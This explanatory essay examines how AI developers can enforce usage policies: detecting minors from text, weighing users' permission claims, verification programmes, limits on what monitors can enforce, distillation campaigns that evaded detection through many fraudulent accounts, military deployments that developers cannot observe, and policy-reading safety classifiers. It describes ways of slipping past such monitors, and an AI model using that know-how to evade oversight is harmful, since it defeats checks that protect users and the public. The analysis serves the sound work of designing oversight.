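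A few accounts run by adults imitating children aren't enough to estimate an error rate. The system also relies on patterns over time, and a week may be too short to show them. But if OpenAI treats a week of data as incomplete information, the accounts should have defaulted to the teen version. Perhaps the stated age of 19 was enough for a confident prediction.

The failure to act on explicit statements of age is harder to explain. ChatGPT correctly referred to the user as 13 in its replies, but the account's settings still didn't change. To fix this, OpenAI would have to connect the information in the conversation to the system that sets the restrictions. Better inference from writing style would not be enough.

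In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who writes for the organisation that ran the test, argues that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before giving anyone access. Strict checks at sign-up would probably stop many teenagers who lie about their age, but they would also require hundreds of millions of adults to submit a selfie or an ID, which most adults currently never have to do.

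### What writing reveals about a person

A deployer's monitor may have only the conversation from which to judge who the user is. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can detect minors from dialogue alone. They built 8,328 synthetic conversations in Chinese and tested the model on 1,665 in which nobody stated an age or a school year. The adults were deliberately difficult cases, such as university students and people preparing for professional exams.

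The system has the model collect short quotations as evidence and identify whom each one is about. A mother who mentions her son's homework should not count as a schoolchild, and neither should a man remembering his own schooldays. The system detected 90% of the minors, and 94% of its flags were correct. The same model with a plain instruction detected 88% of the minors, and 83% of its flags were correct.

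Half of the test speakers were minors, which makes the flags look more reliable than they would be in most products. The published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 6%. If only one user in ten were a minor, about 62% of the flags would be correct. The false alarm rate might be lower with ordinary adults, who resemble teenagers less, but real teenagers may leave fewer clues than synthetic ones. If the evidence is insufficient, the system labels the speaker an adult, whereas OpenAI's stated default is to assume a minor.

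People find this task difficult too. Fifty adults read 40 of the dialogues, most of them chosen to be hard, and labelled 73% correctly on average. They labelled 55% of the borderline dialogues correctly, barely better than guessing.

Other recent measurements are in a similar range or lower. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) used a classifier to find online posts by teenagers. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of the classifier's flags were correct, but it found only 74% of the teenagers' posts, even though it could use direct statements of age. In *Aged to Perfection* (2025), the best classifier sorted speakers of conversational English into the right age group 73% of the time. Classifiers that used only vocabulary features performed close to chance.

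Average accuracy can hide large errors about people who don't write as others expect. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six AI models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. The models first matched the answers to the three writers, where guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, the models estimated ages without being given options to choose from. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years or gave a range that included 17.

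| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Correct age for the 17-year-old, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

The three weakest models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old. Their high confidence is a problem for any monitor that restricts people only when its confidence is high. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they run against stereotype, so the percentages don't estimate how often models misjudge age in general. But the results show that a teenager can pass as an adult without trying, by writing as they would for a teacher.

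Short texts make it even harder to estimate a child's age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested models on recordings of children and on transcripts of the same speech. When the transcripts covered six seconds of speech instead of 30, Gemini's average estimate rose from 11.3 years to 16.2, and Nemotron's rose from 14.9 to 22.4. Every model's estimate was lower and closer to the true age when it had the audio. A chatbot that receives one typed line has less information than any of these models had. If a service also lets people retry an age check, a child can get through with a single wrong estimate.

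*GraphProfiler* (2026) also has models infer education, income, occupation and place of residence from a person's texts. It instructs them to use concrete clues instead of stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the texts contain no such clues. On occupation, *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) found that most mistakes were between neighbouring categories. Such mistakes hardly matter for advertising, but they matter for authorisation because licensing laws often distinguish between neighbouring occupations, such as nurse and doctor or paralegal and lawyer.

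A monitor might do better by identifying the user and then checking a public register of licences. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) suggests that identifying some people is becoming feasible. Its system matched pseudonymous profiles to each other from their text, finding up to 68% of the true matches with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none. A developer that used this technique to check credentials would have to deanonymise honest users along with dishonest ones. A name in a register would also not show that the owner of a particular computer had agreed to a test.

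### Permission from the owner

Anthropic forbids people from trying to "discover or exploit vulnerabilities" in a system "without authorization of the system owner". Six of the eight prohibitions in that part of its policy mention a lack of authorisation in some form. The policy exempts security research on systems the user owns or operates, work the owner has authorised, and work within the scope of a bug bounty, a programme in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and usually pays for what they find.

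A scan looks the same with or without permission, but some forms of permission are easier to check than others. Many companies publish the scope of their bug bounties, so a monitor with web access could compare the target's address with the published list. A private contract between a hospital and a security firm leaves no public record. Anthropic can check its own records when it grants the permission, as it does for researchers whom it allows to try to bypass Claude's safeguards. A government agency may have a contract with Anthropic that changes some of the restrictions, and a monitor would then need that contract as well as the log to know which rules apply.

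Anthropic's weapons rules forbid modifying a biological agent to change how deadly or transmissible it is, with no exemption for authorised work. A monitor can therefore apply them without information about who approved the experiment, although this work may still be hard to distinguish from ordinary virology.

### What a typed claim is worth

Users can claim to have permission. Suppose half of the people who ask a model to scan a company's network are authorised. If 40% of the authorised users say they have permission and only 4% of the others falsely say so, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of permission from 50% to about 91%. Now suppose unauthorised users learn that the claim gets them help, and 40% of them start making it too. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, so the claim leaves the probability at 50%.

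A user's claim to have permission is informative as long as people without permission don't bother to make it. If a model ignores such claims when deciding what to do, the ones it receives may be fairly honest. Once it starts rewarding them, people without permission will make them too, and the claims will become unreliable. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the security company Irregular, gives the example of a request that opens by saying the user wants to test for bugs in "my own system", which anyone can add with no effort.

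Some claims remain credible because the user has little to gain by lying. A user who writes "I'm 13" on an adult account, or admits to having no permission, can expect more restrictions. The testers lied about being 13, but few ordinary adults have a reason to do so, unless they are writing fiction or quoting a child. A developer can reasonably act on such a statement even if it doesn't believe every user who claims to be an adult.

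A claim can also conflict with the rest of the log. If a user says he runs a server and then asks who operates it, his claim is much less likely to be true. A detailed claim gives a monitor more to compare, but a careful liar can prepare the details or ask another chatbot for plausible ones. Lying is riskier when the claim includes the client's name and a contact who can confirm the job, provided that someone might call. A false claim may also be useful later as evidence of deception if the system's owner complains.

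An account's history is harder to fake than a claim typed into a prompt, although an attacker can build up a harmless history or steal an account that has one. Irregular suggests treating a new user who immediately asks for advanced attack techniques differently from one with a long record of defensive research. It also recommends considering how difficult the technique is and how recently the vulnerability became public. Most people who need expert techniques work for known organisations that can pass an identity check, and a newly announced vulnerability is more dangerous than one that most companies have already patched.

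A developer with several kinds of weak evidence can do more than answer or refuse. Irregular's options are to allow the request, allow it and watch the account, allow it after verification, refuse it and watch the account, or simply refuse.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

An *attestation* is evidence from outside the conversation that supports a claim about the user, such as a checked identity document or an employer's confirmation. It can distinguish two people who send the same text.

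Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program for people whose legitimate work its real-time safeguards would otherwise block. Applicants who meet a programme's criteria can get access with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI also has trusted access schemes for vetted users. Approval under Anthropic's programmes changes what the safeguards block, but the authorization clause still applies. A verified penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses) still breaks the policy if she attacks a stranger's network instead of a client's, though she may face fewer automatic blocks.

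*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes building such checks into the way a model answers. A classifier would sort each output into a risk category, and the user would receive it only if she had the credentials for that category. Most content would require none. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from its representatives. A third party would check these credentials. If the classifier was confident that an output belonged to a restricted category, the system would refuse and name the missing credential. In borderline cases it would answer and keep a more detailed log.

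The more unusual part of the proposal puts the classifier inside the model. It uses *gradient routing*, a training technique that limits which parts of a model each example can adjust. Developers would route virology examples to a small expert module and train a gate to switch that module on whenever an answer needs virology knowledge. If a user asked which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, the gate would switch the module on and trigger a check of her credentials, and the model would stop writing if she lacked them.

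This would avoid a weakness of separate monitors, which are often smaller than the model they monitor and may miss content that it can understand. A model would have an incentive to recognise advanced virology, because it needs the module to answer well. But Wybitul reports no experiments, and the evidence for gradient routing came from smaller models. Someone running open weights could also ignore the credential check. Basic textbook material would remain open to everyone, so an attacker could still assemble the parts of a plan that require nothing more advanced.

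The title of the paper promises too much in any case. Credentials separate a virologist from a stranger but can't separate two virologists with different aims. The available checks all leave something of this kind open:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Live selfie | The approximate age of the person in front of the camera | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Government ID matched to a selfie | A date of birth and an identity | Profession, purpose and later users |
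| Confirmation from an employer or university | That the person belongs to it | Whether it approved this project |
| Approval under Anthropic's cyber programme | That the applicant met the programme's criteria | Whether the owner of a given system agreed to a test |

To check permission, a developer could ask users to prove that they control the target. For instance, before scanning a website, the user might have to place a short code on it. This would be much better evidence of the owner's permission than any professional credential, though an intruder who already controls the site could add the code too.

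### What verification costs

Wybitul acknowledges that access controls would reduce privacy, create unequal access and inconvenience people whose harmless requests the classifier misjudges. Background logging would continue for verified users, so a company could connect sensitive research questions to a confirmed name and employer. If a third party does the check, as Persona does for OpenAI, the developer does not hold the documents, but another company has to store and protect the IDs, if only for a week.

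Verification also changes how a developer should treat people who don't verify. Suppose 100,000 people ask for the same dangerous detail, and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that 90% of the honest people verify, and 10% of the malicious ones manage to.

| Group | Honest | Malicious | Honest people per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 99,900 | 100 | 999 |
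| Verified | 89,910 | 10 | 8,991 |
| Not verified | 9,990 | 90 | 111 |

A developer that weighs the benefit to honest users against the harm from malicious ones can now give verified users help that would have been too risky to give the whole group. It should be stricter than before with everyone else, because the honest people who left the group had lowered its average risk. The 9,990 who remain have not changed their behaviour, but the developer now estimates that each is about nine times as likely to be malicious.

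Some users will be unverified because they refused to give up their privacy, and others because they had no way to qualify. Wybitul's institutional check would exclude a retired virologist, a self-taught security researcher and a student whose university doesn't answer the verification email. Persona accepts different documents in different countries, so even a plain age check can be easier for some adults than for others. A developer could accept references or published work instead of an employer's confirmation, but someone would have to assess these case by case, and forgeries would get through more often.

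## What happens to an output after it leaves the model

A developer normally cannot see what happens to an output after the model sends it, even if the developer has verified its users. But some rules concern what happens next, such as whether a professional reviews the answer or whether a rival company trains a model on it. A result from computer security helps explain why a monitor can enforce only some rules while a system runs.

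### Rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, because the messages might leak the file's contents. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and block sending once it has. The same rule could stop an AI agent from sending email after it has read customer records.

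Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. If R is the set of runs that obey the rule, then for every run σ outside R there is some number i such that

σ[..i]τ ∉ R for every continuation τ,

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. A program that has read a file and then sent a message has broken the rule, whatever it does next.

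A monitor cannot enforce a rule that has no deadline, because no finite record can prove a breach. Suppose a shared printer must never keep anyone waiting forever. However long someone has waited, the printer might still serve them in the next minute. A maximum wait of ten minutes would make the rule enforceable.

Other rules fail because nobody can tell from a single run whether they were broken. Suppose a chatbot that knows a patient's diagnosis tells a visitor to come back on Tuesday. Whether the reply leaks the diagnosis depends on what the chatbot would have said if the diagnosis had been different. If it says "Tuesday" only when the patient has cancer, the reply reveals the diagnosis, even though the conversation looks harmless on its own.

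Basin et al. (2012) and others have since relaxed some of Schneider's assumptions, for instance by letting a monitor add or suppress steps instead of only stopping the program. But a monitor still can't enforce a rule about events it never observes, which is the main difficulty with downstream use. The rule "A doctor must review a diagnosis before the patient receives it" is a safety property, and a clinic's software could enforce it by holding every message until a doctor signs it. The developer's monitor can't do this, because the signature and delivery happen after the run it watches has ended.

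### Review and disclosure

Anthropic also requires human review for many decisions outside medicine, including insurance claims, job applications and evictions. The review must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change the recommendation.

Suppose an insurer asks Claude whether to pay for a customer's water damage, and Claude recommends denying the claim. An experienced claims handler might spend half an hour reviewing the file, or the insurer's software might issue the denial automatically. The developer's log would be the same in both cases. The insurer might state in the system prompt that a person checks every decision, but the developer could not confirm this from the log.

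The log contains better evidence if the model delivers the decision itself. If Claude recommends a denial and immediately calls a tool that emails the customer, probably nobody reviewed the decision. But the tool might put the email in a queue for a manager to approve, and the developer would need to know how the insurer built the tool to rule that out.

A monitor can also recognize from the output some cases that need no human review. Where the law permits, Anthropic lets an insurer pay a claim in full on the model's recommendation without a human check, because the decision is wholly favourable to the customer. Denials and reduced payments still need review, so the monitor can limit its search to those, though it can't tell which ones a person reviewed.

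The duty to disclose AI's involvement is also hard to check. Claude could add a notice to every denial letter it drafts, but the insurer could delete the notice before sending the letter. A draft without a notice doesn't prove a breach either, because the notice might be part of the insurer's letter template.

The wording sets no deadline for this disclosure, so it resembles the printer rule. Even an auditor with all of the insurer's records might find that the insurer had not told the customer yet but could still do so tomorrow. A court would probably expect the notice within a reasonable time, but a monitor needs a specific limit. Anthropic's separate rule for consumer chatbots is more precise. It requires the operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A monitor can check the first message, but it may not see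 a notice on the web page around the chat.

### Training another model on the outputs

Anthropic forbids customers from training AI models on Claude's outputs without permission. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A monitor can't tell from a single answer whether someone will later use it for training. But a company that wants to copy a model's abilities needs many answers, and collecting them can leave a pattern in the traffic.

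In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary software product could generate in a day. The accounts were much more suspicious as a group. TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude* lists three signs: high volumes of requests for a narrow set of capabilities, repetitive prompts, and coordination between accounts.

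The copiers tried to hide these signs. According to SecurityBrief Asia, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another could replace it.

A joint advisory on copying by Chinese companies from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), adds further signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. It also recommends that model developers and cloud companies compare their records, because the copiers spread requests across several providers. Most of the signs have innocent explanations too:

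| Sign in the traffic | An honest customer who might produce it |
|---|---|
| Many similar prompts from different accounts | A company whose staff all use the same template |
| Heavy use from the first day | A start-up launching its product |
| Millions of requests for one narrow task | A retailer sorting customer complaints |
| Repeated requests for step-by-step reasoning | A publisher preparing worked solutions for a textbook |

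Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. An honest customer might switch that quickly too, but the combined evidence is much harder to explain innocently.

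Anthropic can also close the accounts without proving that anyone trained a model, because it separately forbids fraudulent payment methods, access from unsupported regions and the use of several accounts to avoid detection. These rules are easier to apply than the ban on training because the evidence comes from account records.

The copying has since grown. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times as many as the three February campaigns combined. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would still leave about 15 million exchanges. The 90 to 99%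 estimate presumably excludes copying that Anthropic has not discovered.

Some copying may produce no unusual traffic. ClawBeat reports that some of the labs bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. Those users may have been asking Claude for help with ordinary work, so a monitor would have had nothing to detect. A hobbyist who trains a small model on a few hundred saved answers would be just as hard to find.

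The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the data is less useful for training. This could reduce the harm without requiring proof of anyone's purpose. But if a monitor mistook the retailer sorting complaints for a copier, the retailer might receive worse answers without ever finding out, whereas it would notice an account suspension.

### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

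A developer may be unable to observe any of the work the US Department of Defense does with its model. Scientific American reports that Claude became available in late 2024 on a secure platform run by Palantir, a software company with many military contracts. By public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems.

Anthropic allowed the department some uses that it forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these restrictions were "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

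The government version of Claude included a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything. The scores were some evidence of how the department used Claude, but Anthropic, which wrote the restrictions, could not read them.

This became a public issue after US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid, but Axios could not establish what Claude had done (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). A senior official said that Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software, and that the question worried the Pentagon because it suggested the company might disapprove.

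Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with partners such as Palantir. The accounts conflict about whether Anthropic asked, but neither contains any indication that it could look up the answer. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always followed its usage policy. Given what the court found, that confidence must have rested mainly on what the department and its contractors told the company.

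By then the two sides were arguing about the restrictions. In autumn 2025 the department had asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had no technical means to block a use, but a contractual ban could still matter. Officials might hesitate to order a use that their own lawyers considered a breach, and an employee who reported it could cite a written rule.

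The administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security. Its original case depended on Anthropic having backdoor access to its models after the military deployed them. The California court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The lack of access helped Anthropic show that it couldn't sabotage the military's systems, but also meant the company couldn't check whether the military kept to the contract.

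The court ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026. A month later, in a parallel case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The appeals court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

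### OpenAI's three red lines

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's technology may not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argues that the agreement protects these red lines better than a usage policy alone would.

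The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI controls the classifiers and other safeguards around them, which it calls the "safety stack". Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. The arrangement should at least give OpenAI's software access to prompts and outputs, which is more than Anthropic had. How much that software can verify depends on the red line.

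**Autonomous weapons.** OpenAI does not supply models for "edge" devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. It says fully autonomous weapons would need such a model, so the agreement rules them out. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal views in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, explains that a main advantage of autonomous drones is that they keep working when an enemy jams their communications, which a drone that depends on the cloud could not do. He also thinks nobody was realistically going to fly a killer drone with a large cloud model, so the restriction may have prevented little.

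The architecture does not prevent a cloud model from helping to choose targets, a use Barak considers possible in the future. OpenAI's classifiers could probably recognize a request to rank targets, but what matters is whether a person makes the final decision. Laperruque (2026) warns in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* about human review that exists only in name. He cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target. A log of prompts and outputs would not reveal such haste, though a military system that recorded the time of each approval could.

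The contract's prohibition is also narrower than the red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A monitor would therefore need to know both what the model was doing and which rules applied to the weapon.

A few days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published an additional clause. Under the clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with data bought from commercial sellers. Whether a use violates the clause therefore depends on its purpose. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find everyone who visited two mosques in the same week. The analyst might be looking for Americans, or the data might come from phones abroad and happen to include some Americans,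 and the query could be identical in either case.

Incidental surveillance can still affect many people. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the purchase would have covered nearly a million Americans, although the military could say it had not intended to track them.

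He also points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. If that meaning applies, OpenAI would be monitoring the wrong activity, because the department could buy the data without using a model, and the queries that passed through OpenAI's classifiers might not count as surveillance. The clause's reference to the "use" of commercial data supports a broader reading, but the clause doesn't define its key terms.

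Barak argues that a monitor doesn't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance by definition involves a large number of people. This is a good argument about detection, since a classifier that caught only 1% of surveillance queries would still produce about 100 flags for an operation with 10,000 queries. But if the department also sent 10 million permitted queries and the classifier flagged 0.1% of them, those 100 flags would be mixed with 10,000 false ones. Grouping queries by account or project might make the operation stand out, but it would not show whether the department had tracked Americans deliberately.

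The monitor also can't just look for queries about Americans, because the payroll and medical records of the department's own personnel are full of American names. The department has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

As another protection, OpenAI excluded the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement. A monitor can check which office an account belongs to, but Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another part of the department run a search for it. The account would then belong to a permitted office, and the log might not show who wanted the result.

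**High-stakes decisions.** OpenAI's example is a "social credit" system that scores citizens. A classifier could detect a request to rate people by trustworthiness, but not whether an official considered the rating carefully or applied it automatically. The contract again covers only decisions for which existing rules require human approval.

Barak describes a harder case, in which a government replaces its tax inspectors with AI agents and orders them to audit its political opponents. Each agent would receive a normal-looking order to examine someone's tax return, with no sign of why that person had been chosen. A reviewer might detect the bias by comparing everyone selected with everyone passed over. That would require information about people's politics and about taxpayers the agents never examined, which the log of audits wouldn't contain.

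OpenAI says its staff provide a further check. An engineer who works alongside analysts may learn things that a classifier can't detect, such as what a project is for. The Intercept questions how a few technical experts could oversee such a large organization. It also cites a CNBC report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a breach, but it would first have to discover the breach and be willing to defend its interpretation of words such as "intentionally".

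The published passages also leave unclear whether OpenAI's classifiers may block a lawful use. They let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it retains full control over its safety stack.

More documents appeared in September 2026, when The Intercept obtained over 400 pages through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 to build prototypes for the military. All four contain an "information sharing" provision that creates a two-way exchange of data between the company and the Pentagon. The vendors may therefore learn a good deal about intended uses while they develop a system, but they may not be able to see how the military uses the finished product. The California court found that Anthropic lacked direct visibility even though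 its agreement contained this provision.

The documents are heavily redacted, and the parties dispute one of the most relevant passages. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a document updating OpenAI's agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an earlier draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If the clause had been in force, OpenAI could still have monitored the model, but it would have lost one way to stop a forbidden use before it happened.

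PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reports that the department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services, partly to avoid depending on one vendor. Each vendor's monitor would see only that vendor's share of the department's work.

### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model may forbid a use in its licence, but it has no log of how people use the model. Users can also change the model and remove any monitor that came with it. Chae and colleagues say that these developers often have no practical way to detect what people do with their models, or to remedy it.

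Suppose a hospital downloads a model whose licence prohibits medical diagnosis, trains it further on patient records and gives it to its doctors. The developer doesn't see any of the prompts. It might learn about the breach from a research paper, an advertisement or a former employee, and could then threaten to sue. If the hospital keeps the tool private, the developer will probably never find out.

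A lawsuit might also fail. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them. Licences for open models rely heavily on copyright, which requires a human author, so it is uncertain whether it protects model weights. A developer can write a custom licence that restricts use, as Meta does for its Llama models, but it can't call the result open source under the standard definition, which prohibits discrimination between fields of use.

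Even when a product is public, people may not be able to tell which model it contains. Developers adapt open models, train new ones on their outputs and republish the results, and Chae and colleagues find that model cards rarely disclose this history in a standard form. The US agencies' advisory lists gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, among the models that Moonshot used for distillation. If Moonshot ran its own copy, OpenAI's traffic records would not include that use.

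OpenAI can't control where other people install the same model's weights, which it has already published. It can honor its promise to keep its technology off edge devices only for the systems it supplies under its Pentagon agreement. A buyer who put the published weights on a drone would not need OpenAI's cloud or its classifiers.

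## Turning a restriction into something a monitor can check

A developer that can't see why people use its model or what they do with the answers can still write a narrower rule about something it can see. An *observable proxy* is a rule about text or tool calls that stands in for a restriction the monitor can't check directly. A hospital uses a similar proxy when it forbids physicians to refer patients to their own practices, whatever the reason.

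### Rewriting a rule in five steps

1. List the facts that decide whether someone has broken the restriction.
2. Mark where each fact could be seen: in the text, in the account record, in an attestation from outside, or nowhere.
3. Write a proxy that uses only the facts the monitor can see.
4. List the permitted uses that the proxy will catch and the forbidden uses that it will miss.
5. Assign the remaining facts to a contract, an audit or a verification check.

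For example, Anthropic forbids people to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. A monitor can usually tell from the text whether the posts are pseudonymous and whether the model is helping to name their author. The user might be the author, checking how easily strangers could trace her. An attestation could settle whether she is, since she could post a code from the old account. The monitor can't see an intention to harass or harm unless the user mentions it.

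A workable proxy is to flag any answer that names or locates the author of pseudonymous posts. It will flag a reporter tracing a network of fake accounts, although Anthropic's policy expressly allows journalism that doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. It will also miss a stalker who asks about the author's dialect in one chat and profession in another, then works out the name himself. Extending the proxy to any clue about an author would flag the stalker, but also a history student asking who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. The developer could instead sign a contract with the reporter's newspaper to cover its investigations, and look into complaints from people who have been unmasked.

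The table applies the same steps to six clauses from Anthropic's current policy, one for each kind of restriction. The proxies are invented.

| Restriction | Proxy | Permitted use it catches | Forbidden use it misses | What is left, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content: "Engage in erotic chats" | Flag sexual messages in which the model plays a partner | A therapist rehearsing a session with a couple | Role play in agreed code words | Audit of sampled chats |
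| Purpose: unmasking people in order to harm them | Flag answers that name or locate a pseudonymous author | A reporter tracing fake accounts | A stalker who asks for one clue per chat | Contracts with newsrooms, and complaints |
| The user: evading a ban with a different account | Flag new accounts that share a card or device with a banned one | The banned person's flatmate, on a shared computer | The banned person, on a friend's account | Identity check |
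| Permission: monitoring devices "without authorization of the system owner" | Flag code that copies a device's messages and hides itself | A company testing whether its own phones detect spyware | An ordinary backup app that a man secretly sets up on his wife's phone | Proof of control over the device, or a contract |
| Downstream use: submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution" | Flag complete essays written to a pasted assignment brief | A student whose course allows AI | A student who describes the assignment in her own words | The university's own checks |
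| Human review: a qualified person must review a decision to reject a job candidate | Block the tool call that sends a rejection unless the log contains an approval | A recruiter who approved the rejection in another system | A recruiter who approves 200 rejections without reading them | Audit of approval times and a sample of files |

A better classifier could reduce both errors for the erotic chat clause, because the evidence is in the conversation. It would help much less with the next four clauses, where even a classifier that understood the text perfectly would flag the reporter and miss the friend's account. The recruitment proxy adds evidence by making the employer record an approval that the log would otherwise lack. Anthropic can't add this step from outside, because the employer has to build it into its own software.

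### Classifiers that read a policy

A monitor then has to apply the proxy to every conversation. Older safety classifiers learn a fixed list of harm categories in training, so changing a rule means retraining them. Newer ones take the written policy as input along with the text to be judged. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reason through the policy before answering. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added teen safety policies written as prompts for these models.

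A model can get many verdicts right without reading the policy, by relying on a general sense of what is offensive. To prevent this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model on contradictory policies. One hate speech policy might ban slights against many groups and another only violent threats against a few. The same text could therefore have different correct labels, and the model could do well only by reading the policy it was given.

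Their policies have a definition, lists of what counts as a violation and what is exempt, and some borderline examples. They deliberately left out criteria that require outside information or guesswork, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The same distinction separates the second and third steps above.

They also had a practical way to find ambiguous wording. A language model rewrote each policy in different words with the same meaning, and an automated system labelled the same texts under both versions. People then read only the texts whose labels differed, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels nearly matched. The measure of agreement was *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate:

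F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

The test required an F1 above 0.9. A developer that applied it to the unmasking proxy would soon have to decide whether "probably a nurse in northern England" counts as locating someone. The test can't show whether the proxy is a good substitute for the original rule, because two wordings of a bad proxy can agree perfectly.

### How accurate they are

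OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly under all of them. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI classifier. Single verdicts are more reliable than these scores, since a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two public test sets, the released models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%.

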